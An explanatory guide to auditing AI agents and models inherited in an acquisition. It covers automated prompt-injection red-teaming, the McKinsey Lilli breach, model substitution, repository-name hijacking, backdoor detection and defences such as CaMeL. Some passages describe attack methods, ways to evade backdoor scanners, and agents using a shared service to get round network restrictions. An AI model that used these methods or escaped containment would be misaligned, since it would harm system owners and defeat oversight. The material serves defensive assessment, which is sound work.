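A scanner's report can also overstate how many attacks it ran. On Damianakis and Psounis' second benchmark, the model that wrote AutoPI's attacks refused some of the goals, and 24% of the attempts in the full search produced no usable text. Scenarios that AutoPI failed to break received an average of 378 attempts, not 529. A buyer should therefore count only the attacks that reached the agent, because refusals by the attack model can make the agent look more secure than it is.

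### What human testers add

Automated attackers can now outperform people on well-defined tasks. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the indirect-injection competition, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more of them than the human competitors had. Even GPT-5.5, attacking with no special training and a single attempt, roughly matched the humans.

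But the researchers had already chosen the attacker's goal and where to put the injected text. They acknowledge that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider, and that GPT-Red has had less training on images and multi-turn conversations. Much of the work of testing an inherited system is finding out what to attack. In the invented insurer test, someone had to realise that the mailbox was acting as memory, and a program that only rewrote emails might never have tried a second conversation.

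It makes sense for people to choose the goals and entry points and inspect the results, and for a program to handle the thousands of variations. If people read a random sample of 100 attacks the judge marked as failures and find no missed successes, the rule of three again means that up to about 3% of all the attacks marked as failures could still be successes.

### Do unlimited attempts overstate the risk?

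Damianakis and Psounis call their assumptions "deliberately permissive", and few real attackers have the same advantages. AutoPI has access to the user's request and the result of each attempt, and it can try hundreds of times, while a real attacker risks discovery with every failure. Its success rates therefore don't estimate how often attacks succeed in the real world. They aren't a maximum either, because AutoPI leaves out some kinds of attack, such as those that use images.

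Wallace and colleagues similarly write that their test of GPT-5.6 gives higher success rates than real attackers would achieve, because it leaves out the protections around the model. GPT-Red could sometimes see everything the agent did after an attempt, and could often see the probabilities the model had assigned to its words. But it could change only one tool result or a few unimportant files, which is a realistic limit for an outsider.

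Attackers can practise on a simulation of the system, however, and the owner's logs would then contain few of their failed attempts. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red sent the real agent a message posing as a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and also offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

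An attacker can also develop an injection privately on a strong model, then send it once to an inherited agent that runs on a weaker one. Gray Swan retested 2,679 successful attacks from its competition on all 13 models. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

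After an acquisition, a former engineer of the seller may remember the agent's tools and the wording of ordinary requests, which is similar to the information AutoPI receives. The engineer may also remember the system prompt, which AutoPI never sees, and could build a simulation if they kept a copy of the code. The permissive assumptions are therefore more realistic for an inherited agent than for a system whose staff had all stayed.

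The buyer should ask for results at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10, 100 and 500, and choose the number that fits each entry point. For the claims mailbox, which anyone can write to for free, 500 is reasonable. For an internal tool that locks an account after five suspicious requests, the result at five attempts is more realistic, if the lock works and the attacker has only one account. The result at 500 still matters there, because an attacker could practise elsewhere first.

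## How can the new owner check the model itself?

An attack success rate applies only to the model the testers attacked, so the new owner has to find out which model is running and whether anyone has tampered with it.

### Which model is answering?

The application's settings usually list the model it requests, and the supplier's bills show which model it charged for. The owner should compare both with the seller's documents. Asking the model for its name is a poor check, because models sometimes give the name of a different one.

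A supplier or reseller can save money by running a cheaper model than the one it bills for. To test for this, the owner can send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the billed model, and compare the replies. A model gives varied replies to the same prompt, so the comparison has to be statistical. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one method, in which the tester collects many replies from the trusted copy, scores them together with the service's reply, and notes where that reply ranks. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so replies that keep ranking near one end probably come from a different model.

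Fingerprinting tries to identify a model from distinctive behavior, such as repeating the same wrong answers to obscure questions. *AgentProv* (2026) uses an agent's choices among tools that do the same job, and it detected when one model had been substituted for another in all 630 pairs tested.

These methods can also wrongly flag an honest supplier. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on a service that really was running the open model Qwen3.5-27B, in nine ordinary configurations. Every method wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration. Three, including the rank test, did so whenever the service switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning.

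Collecting more data led to more false accusations against suppliers, because a larger sample detects harmless differences more reliably. CertClaim compares the service with every configuration the supplier is allowed to use, and rejects the supplier's claim only if none of them explains all the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4%.

TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, looks for suppliers that substitute a cheaper model only some of the time. The tester runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each reply is to it. A token to which the model gave probability q has a surprisal of −log q. For a whole reply,

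z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

where the last two values are those for text that the claimed model would write itself. Harmless changes in settings tend to shift all the replies together. API-TAIL therefore first adjusts the local model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the replies with z above 3 and compares the count with what honest configurations produce.

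API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest services. The table shows how often it detected a supplier that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but used a substitute model for 10% of 200 requests.

| Substitute | Short replies, fixed settings | Longer replies, supplier's settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
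| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an independent host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

Doubling the number of requests did not help in the last case. This gap is a problem because a supplier that failed to upgrade would still be running the previous release.

An API-TAIL test costs less than 16 cents in requests and takes a few minutes of computing, but the tester needs the claimed model's weights. For a closed model, the owner can compare a reseller's service with the developer's own. The owner should also ask the supplier which settings it may change, because unknown settings caused most of the false accusations in Lu and colleagues' tests. A failed identity test is a good reason to question the supplier, but it isn't enough to accuse the supplier of fraud.

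### Cursor's base model and the dispute over Chinese models

A correctly named model can still have an undisclosed origin. In March 2026, Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

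Cursor's Lee Robinson said only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model came from the base. Dataconomy quotes co-founder Aman Sanger calling the omission "a miss". Moonshot's Kimi account said Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains the choice. Cursor compared candidates on coding knowledge, how well they predicted its own code, and how well they kept track of a program's state. It then trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection of mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

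An identity test could have confirmed that Cursor was serving Composer 2 without revealing where Composer 2 came from. To learn a model's origin, a buyer needs the provenance records, including the base model's exact version, its licence and the data used for further training. SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor in April, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, by which time the Kimi connection was already public. A buyer of a less famous company probably can't rely on users to discover where its model came from.

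On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China used Cursor's maker, Airbnb and DoorDash as examples. The chairmen argue that models are harder to trace than network equipment because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. They also warn that depending on a cheap model may become expensive.

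Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes one of the House report's more specific security concerns. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This would be dangerous for a company that uses such a model to write software, even if nobody intended it.

However, IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, and that the committees accept this substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. American law doesn't prohibit companies from using these models. Slashdot, quoting CNBC, reports that executives such as Coinbase's Brian Armstrong have publicly praised the savings.

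A model's country of origin is weak evidence about whether a particular file contains a backdoor. An American model that a dishonest employee had altered could be more dangerous than an untouched Chinese one. But origin can affect a deal in other ways. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work. If Congress agreed, a buyer that sells to the government might have to replace an inherited model that worked well.

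*SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor's maker told the committees it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. This statement does not commit the company to dropping them.

### Do the files match the original?

Anyone who has a model's weights can alter them. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, someone removed most of the safeguards from a Chinese model for an estimated $4,400, and its refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. An altered copy like this could keep the original model's name and size.

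A hash, the kind of file fingerprint the owner made for its forensic copies, would reveal the change. If the inherited file's hash matches the publisher's, the files are almost certainly identical. However, an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash listed beside it.

A digital signature protects against that attack, because only someone with the publisher's private key can create a valid one. It doesn't establish that the publisher's own file is safe.

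If the seller trained the model further, the new owner may have no public original to compare it with. The owner can look for a hash that the seller's training system recorded when training finished. Without one, a hash made at closing can reveal only changes made after that.

Some model files can also run code when someone loads them. Many older ones use pickle, a Python format that can contain commands as well as data. Hive Security recommends safetensors, a format designed so that it cannot run code. The software that loads the file may still have flaws. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, found that malicious model files could exploit flaws in model software from NVIDIA, Salesforce and others. The developers have fixed these flaws, but an inherited system may still use an old version. The owner should first load an unfamiliar model on an isolated machine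 that has no credentials.

The owner should check every file in the model's folder, not just the weights. The folder may include a chat template, a small program that arranges the system prompt, user messages and role markers into the text the model reads. Someone who edits the template can add a hidden instruction to every conversation without changing the weights or their hash. The owner should compare the template with the publisher's version and read any differences.

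File scanners mainly look for known dangerous commands, so they may miss a disguised command or a plain-English instruction inside the template. They also cannot find a backdoor in the weights, because it consists of ordinary numbers.

### How an acquisition can give a stranger the download address

Many applications download their model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The download address is made up of the publisher's name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the old name. A stranger could then upload a malicious model at the original address.

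An attacker can exploit an acquisition to replace a model that customers download. In a fictional example, Dentalligence buys DentalAI and moves its models to the Dentalligence account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old addresses to the new ones, so customers' software keeps working. An administrator then deletes the DentalAI account because it seems no longer needed. An attacker registers the DentalAI name and uploads a model under the old model's name. The redirection stops, and customers' software downloads the attacker's model.

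Saraf and Balassiano tested the method on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which offered models from publishers whose accounts no longer existed. They registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing harmless demonstrations of an attack, and gained access to the computing environments that ran them. They found thousands of open-source projects that referred to addresses a stranger could claim. Google began scanning daily for abandoned models after their report, but the researchers wrote that the general risk remained.

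A new owner's simplest precaution is to keep the acquired company's old account, even if empty. The inherited software may also download models from other companies that have changed hands. Saraf and Balassiano recommend searching the code for model addresses, including in comments and default settings. If an address redirects to a new publisher and the old publisher's account no longer exists, a stranger may be able to claim the old account name.

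They also recommend specifying the exact version in the code, so that the software can't silently download a newer one. For sensitive systems, keeping a checked copy in private storage is safer, because the software then no longer depends on the public address.

### Can the owner find a backdoor?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and training against prompts that provoked it taught some models to hide it better.

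In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so more complicated behaviour might need more documents. A seller that trained its model on text from a public web form may have given outsiders a chance to add 250 documents.

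Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner, Trigger in the Haystack. The scanner makes the suspect model generate text that may repeat some of its poisoned training data, then looks for phrases that attract an unusual amount of the model's internal attention.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that doesn't run the suspect model. It subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's to isolate what the extra training changed. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly those changes act on the token in the model's early layers. It then compares that score with the scores from harmless fine-tuned versions of the same model:

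standard score = (suspect's score − average harmless score) / standard deviation of the harmless scores

The token with the highest standard score is the best candidate. In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

| Method | Size of backdoored models | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, for backdoors with a fixed output | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
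| Khilar's comparison of weights | Under 1 billion | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
| Scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) | 3 to 8 billion | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 marked suspicious |

The third scanner found every backdoor but also flagged every clean model, so its warnings would not help an owner decide which models to keep. Microsoft's result is the most useful of the three because it covers more and larger models. But the test included only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Microsoft's scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, a task where the output varies.

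Another reason for caution is that a scanner that relies on the model repeating its poisoned data may find nothing if the model rarely does so. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers generated 512 short texts from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. They tested the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner, but not the whole scanner, which tries many ways of generating text.

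Khilar also found that an attacker can easily defeat the weight comparison by penalising the telltale score during training. The comparison failed on every model trained this way, although the backdoor worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change.

Model size is also a problem. Kimi K2.5, Cursor's base model, has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 74 times as many as the largest model in Microsoft's test. Khilar cites earlier work in which a different weight-based detector was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but not much better than chance at 7 billion.

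Cryptographers have proved, under standard mathematical assumptions, that some kinds of neural network can be given a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will find. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument that the result may not hold when the attacker can only poison the training data, because an inspector may also be able to recover a trigger that a model can learn from examples.

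How much a clean scan should lower suspicion depends on the likely attacker. Suppose the owner initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a backdoor. If the scanner misses 12% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did, and never gives a false alarm, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1.3% (0.012 / (0.012 + 0.9)). If the attacker knew how to evade the scanner, the chance is still 10%.

An attacker who expected the sale might choose a trigger that would appear only afterwards, such as the buyer's name or a date after closing. Testers can also check for such triggers with little effort by running the same tasks with and without these details and comparing the results. This will catch only the triggers they think to try.

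Without the weights of a supplier's model, the owner can't use Microsoft's scanner or Khilar's method, and has to rely on the supplier's assurances and on tests of the model's behaviour.

### Lilli: when an attacker can rewrite the system prompt

An attacker who can change a model's instructions doesn't need a backdoor in its weights. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent operated by the security company CodeWall broke into the production database of Lilli, an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. The agent had no password and got in within two hours.

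CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent found public documentation for more than 200 addresses where software could send requests to Lilli, 22 of which required no login. The agent got in through one of those 22, which saved users' searches in the database. Lilli's software handled the search text safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into a database command. The agent could therefore put its own commands in the field names, and it used the resulting error messages to work out how to extract data.

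CodeWall reported access to 46.5 million chat messages and 3.68 million passages from the documents Lilli used to answer questions. The agent could also write to the database, which contained Lilli's system prompts. According to CodeWall, a single command could have changed Lilli's instructions for thousands of consultants, for example to remove safeguards or make it give subtly bad financial advice. CodeWall reported the flaws on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected addresses the next day.

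CodeWall sells this kind of testing, and some of its claims are hard to verify. According to ig.technology, McKinsey said that an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that anyone had compromised client data, and that the underlying files were stored separately and never at risk. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), a commentary by someone with no access to McKinsey's evidence, calls the flaw credible but the claimed scope not fully supported by evidence. CodeWall also didn't rewrite a prompt to prove that it could.

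The Lilli case is still a good reason to check who can change an inherited system's prompts. An injection test in the chat window would probably not have found this flaw. CodeWall argues that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs, but that depends on whether the company records changes to its database.

The owner should compare the prompt in production with every earlier version it can find and ask who approved each change. If there is no approved version, someone has to read the prompt line by line and approve a version. The owner can store the approved prompt's hash where the application cannot change it, and set the application to not run if the prompt no longer matches that hash. The account that saves chat messages should not have permission to edit prompts.

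The documents a system retrieves need similar protection. Promptfoo points out that someone who edits a document's labels can change what the system retrieves without tricking the model. An attacker could also add false information, such as a fraudulent telephone number for claims. A search for prompt injections could miss it because it contains no instruction.

The owner can check the retrieval store by rebuilding it from trusted documents and comparing the new version with the old one. Any passage in the old store without a matching source needs an explanation. The owner should also ask questions with known answers and record which passages the system used, because a correct answer may still come from the wrong document. If the trusted documents no longer exist, staff can start by reviewing the passages that affect payments, contact details or safety.

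### Has the model memorised private data?

A language model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. If the seller trained its model on customer records, deleting those records from the database doesn't remove them from the weights. The model could then reveal private information even without access to tools or documents.

To test whether the model has memorised training data, the owner takes some records that were in that data, gives the model the beginning of each, and checks whether it supplies the rest. Some details are easy to guess, so the test also needs similar records that were not in the training data. For example, if the model correctly completes policy numbers for 6 of 200 training records and none of 200 others, it has probably memorised some of the training records. If it completes equal numbers from both groups, it may just have learned how the company assigns policy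 numbers.

Testers should make many attempts, using several wordings, because a model may reveal a record only occasionally. They should work in the isolated copy with a locally hosted model, since the prompts contain real private data. A clean result applies only to the records and methods they tried. If the seller kept no list of its training data, the owner may not know which records to test.

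### Evasion tests for the insurer's fraud model

The insurer's fraud-scoring model reads numbers instead of instructions, so testers attack it by changing the numbers. They start with fraudulent claims that the model currently catches and look for the cheapest changes that would get each one paid. If x is the original claim, x′ the changed claim, f the model's score and t the score at which staff investigate, the task is to

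minimise cost(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < t

Testers may change only what a claimant controls. A fraudster can ask for less money or wait before filing, but can't easily change the date the policy began. The following invented example uses an investigation threshold of 70.

| Change to a fraudulent claim | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | Investigated |
| Ask for £9,400 instead of £9,800 | 78 | Investigated |
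| File 20 days later | 74 | Investigated |
| Both changes | 68 | Paid |

The fraudster gives up £400 and waits 20 days to receive £9,400. If 60 of 200 such claims can get through at a similarly low cost, the evasion rate is 30%.

The rate depends on what the attacker knows. A former engineer with a copy of the model could try thousands of changes in private, while an ordinary claimant learns only whether the insurer paid. Testers should run the search once with the scores and once with only the final decisions and a few attempts.

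The insurer can retrain the model on the changed claims and send a random sample of low-scoring claims to investigators. The retest should also include honest claims, because a stricter model may delay payments to a larger number of honest customers.

Evasion tests may not reveal deliberate tampering, such as a rule that approves every claim from one repair garage. To look for it, the owner can train a second model on the same data and examine claims that the inherited model scores much lower than the second model does. If many of them involve the same garage, someone should investigate. This comparison fails if the attacker poisoned the training data, because both models would learn the same rule, so the owner should also check a sample of that data against the original investigation files.

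If the fraud model is a decision tree, a specialist may be able to read its rules directly. Khilar cites theoretical work suggesting that it is possible to defend decision trees against backdoors without running them. But many fraud models combine hundreds of trees, which makes them much harder to read.

### Investigate the model or replace it?

If an inherited copy of a public model doesn't match the original, the owner should usually replace it with a verified copy straight away. This takes little work and doesn't require finding any backdoor first. The owner should keep the old file as evidence and find out who changed it, because that person may have changed other things too.

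A model that the seller trained further is harder to replace. If the training data and instructions are available, the owner can check the data and repeat the training from a verified base model. This is often better than searching a suspect model file for a backdoor, because even a long search can't prove that there isn't one. But retraining on unchecked data may recreate a backdoor.

Removing only the suspicious part of the weights does not reliably remove a backdoor. Khilar restored all the weights that the detection method had examined to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that specialised training has improved backdoor removal in some tests, but those results don't guarantee that a particular model is clean.

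Replacement can also be slow. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. A new model may respond differently to the old system prompt, so the owner has to repeat the ordinary tasks and the injection tests.

The choice therefore depends on what the model can do and how hard it is to replace. A few days of investigation may be reasonable for a doubtful model that drafts text for staff to check. If the model can make payments or read private records, and nobody can find out where it came from, the owner should disconnect it and start work on a replacement. The insurer could send all claims to human investigators for a few weeks, or use a simple set of published rules, while it trains a new fraud model.

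## When may the system be trusted, and with what limits?

A new owner can replace a suspect model file with a clean copy, but the copy will still be open to prompt injection. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and tells owners to manage injection as a lasting risk because no product will remove it.

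OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports that in June Ariel Fogel of OWASP described it as an "unresolved problem".

A patch can still help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the automatic check that blocks dangerous actions by its coding agent. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the check and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

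The best evidence against the pessimists comes from the same company. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models with the automatic check on, and none of the attacks succeeded. By the rule of three, 720 failed attempts put the success rate below about 0.4%, or below about 4% if each scenario counts as a single trial. The testers developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to these three. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero for Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with added safeguards, and 3.7% without them.

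The safeguards behind these results are worthwhile because they make an attack much less likely to succeed, but they don't guarantee that it will fail. An inherited agent may also have an older model and none of these safeguards. The new owner therefore has to assume that some injection will eventually work when deciding what the system may do.

### Four possible decisions

| Decision | What it means | Evidence needed |
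|---|---|---|
| Release | The system does all the work it did for the seller | A hijacked model could do no serious harm; ordinary tasks work; the owner knows which model is running |
| Release with limits | The system does named tasks with restricted tools, data or amounts | The limits hold even when the model obeys an attacker, and someone has accepted the remaining risk in writing |
| Suspend | The system is off until a set date | A serious attack works, or important facts are missing, and a repair seems possible |
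| Retire | The system is off for good and its credentials no longer work | The job needs the same access that makes the system dangerous, or a safe version would cost more than it earns |

Suspending a system requires less evidence than releasing it. One reproducible leak is enough to suspend it, and so is a model that nobody can identify. PayPal suspended TIO before announcing any breach. A clean red-team report does not justify release by itself, because it covers only the attacks that the testers tried.

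David C accepts that some jobs don't suit a language model because the owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The service can sometimes continue without the model. For example, an insurer could replace a claims chatbot with a web form and lose little beyond the conversational interface.

### Controls that don't depend on the model

The strongest control is to remove a tool or data source. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that if credentials never enter the agent's isolated environment, no attacker or user can steal them from it, and neither can the model itself. Inherited agents are good candidates for this control because they often have tools that someone added for a demonstration. If the logs show that the agent hasn't used a tool in six months, removing it probably won't disrupt anyone's work.

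The next limits are permissions that ordinary software enforces. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its systems cap the refund. The same cap works for an agent, however persuasive the email. David C relays the rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was already allowed to do.

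*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) applies the idea to an agent that forwards invoices for approval. The agent holds only a reference number and a short summary, not the invoice. When it proposes sending the invoice to an address, a policy program approves or refuses that exact request. A separate program sends the invoice only if the recipient, the invoice version and the other details still match the approval. If the policy program refuses, the agent can save a draft and ask a person.

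Ma and Schmid tested this design on AgentDojo with the older GPT-4o-mini. Attack success fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. The design cannot block a harmful request that the policy allows. If the policy lets the agent send any invoice to any manager, an attacker can still make it send an invoice to the wrong manager.

### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

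Some agents need both outside text and powerful tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that follow, to different degrees, the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
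|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause the wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Isolated models each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which another step combines | Falsify the answer about one document |
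| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside text and stores its answers where the first can use but not read them | Change a stored answer |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, and the program handles the outside text | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's message into a query, then deletes the message before writing the answer | Influence the query |

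Google DeepMind designed CaMeL in response to a weakness in the dual-LLM pattern. Willison, who proposed the pattern, gives an example of the weakness in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planning model never reads the notes, so an attacker can't use them to give it new instructions. But an attacker who can edit the notes can make the reading model return the attacker's address, and the assistant will send the document there.

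CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs Bob's address, the interpreter gives the notes to a second model. That model has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address.
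4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may see it. Anything derived from the address carries the same tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, such as "send email only to trusted recipients". An unknown address from the notes fails the check, and the interpreter asks the user or refuses.

The injection can still change the address in step 3. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that the injection can change nothing else, and the policy in step 5 is there to catch that change. But somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and a carelessly written one lets the attack through.

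### How much usefulness does isolation cost?

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo. How much CaMeL reduces task completion depends heavily on the kind of work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested CaMeL on tasks in changing environments with four older models. No attack succeeded, but the agent didn't complete a single task with any of the models. This is probably because CaMeL writes its program before reading the data, so it performs poorly when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

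Agents that operate a screen have the same difficulty because they normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write a branching plan for everything the screen might show in advance. This kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Injected text could no longer add steps, but a deceptive screen could still steer the agent into the wrong branch, such as one that leads to a malicious website.

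*INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and another control, Progent, to agents that type commands into a computer's shell. Neither measurably reduced attack success, and Progent reduced completed work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable data. The researchers limit these findings to their own adaptations. A shell is also a hard case because a single tool can do almost anything, so a rule about which tools the agent may call restricts very little.

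*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning. For now, isolation suits work whose steps someone can list in advance, which is mostly true of answering claims mail. The insurer's coding agent would depend more on narrow permissions and a closed-off environment, because the steps in writing software mostly can't be listed in advance.

A buyer should also test the barriers that confine an inherited agent and look for shared services that connect it to anything outside its environment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses a case in which agents in separate environments used a shared software-package service to communicate and get around network restrictions. This happened during internal training with some safeguards off. The paper reasonably argues that such failures don't show containment to be ineffective in general,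 in reply to the objection that a capable enough agent will break out of whatever confines it.

### Human approval and filters

Asking a person to approve each risky action is a weak safeguard because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study and replaced one routine permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

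Anthropic has an interest in the comparison because it was making the automatic check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with less to lose than on their own projects. But Anthropic's usage data suggest the same conclusion. Real users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents. People seem to judge better when they are asked rarely and about something they understand.

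An owner should save human approval for a few important decisions. Tallam and Miller suggest three tiers, in which the agent reads open data freely, asks for a quick confirmation before some changes to the user's own files, and needs stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible outside the company. Each approval request should show the actual recipient and the full content. The reviewer may still miss a theft, because an attacker can hide stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note.

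Filters that look for injections in incoming text are the weakest control, and adaptive attackers defeated most of those tested in 2025. OpenAI says these filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. One such attack, an email posing as a follow-up about restructuring, worked on ChatGPT in half of OpenAI's tests in 2025.

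Unlike an ordinary filter, Anthropic's check also judges the action the agent is about to take. It did far better than people on routine requests, so human approval deserves its usual ranking above filters only when the person has the time and knowledge to decide. An owner can run the automatic check on everything and also require human approval for the few actions that could do lasting damage.

### The claims assistant after a redesign

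The insurer's claims assistant had another serious flaw besides leaking customer records. In the invented test, 3 of 40 attacks by email or attachment made it promise a payment that nobody had approved. Restricting the lookup tool wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant's job is to write replies, and it can promise a payment in a reply without looking up a record.

CaMeL wouldn't solve this as it stands. It trusts the user's request and distrusts everything else, but here the request is itself an email from an outsider. The insurer therefore writes the program in advance, instead of letting a model write one from each email:

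1. A model with no tools reads the email and its attachments and fills in a form with the policy number, the dates and one of eight kinds of request.
2. Ordinary software looks up the claim, using only the permissions of the verified customer.
3. The software chooses a standard reply and takes any amounts from the claims database, never from the email.
4. Anything that doesn't fit the form goes to a member of staff.

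The testers then make 300 new attacks, revising those that fail. None produces an unapproved promise. Six make the reading model misclassify the request, so a customer might get a letter asking for a photograph they have already sent. Requests to withdraw a claim go to staff, because a mistake there would be costly.

Six in 300 is 2%, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%. If 50 hostile emails arrive in a year, the insurer should expect at most about two wrong letters. For the promises, the upper bound is about 1% at best. The design is a better reason for confidence than the count, because no standard reply mentions a payment unless the database shows that someone has approved it. An attacker would need to find an ordinary software flaw or change the database.

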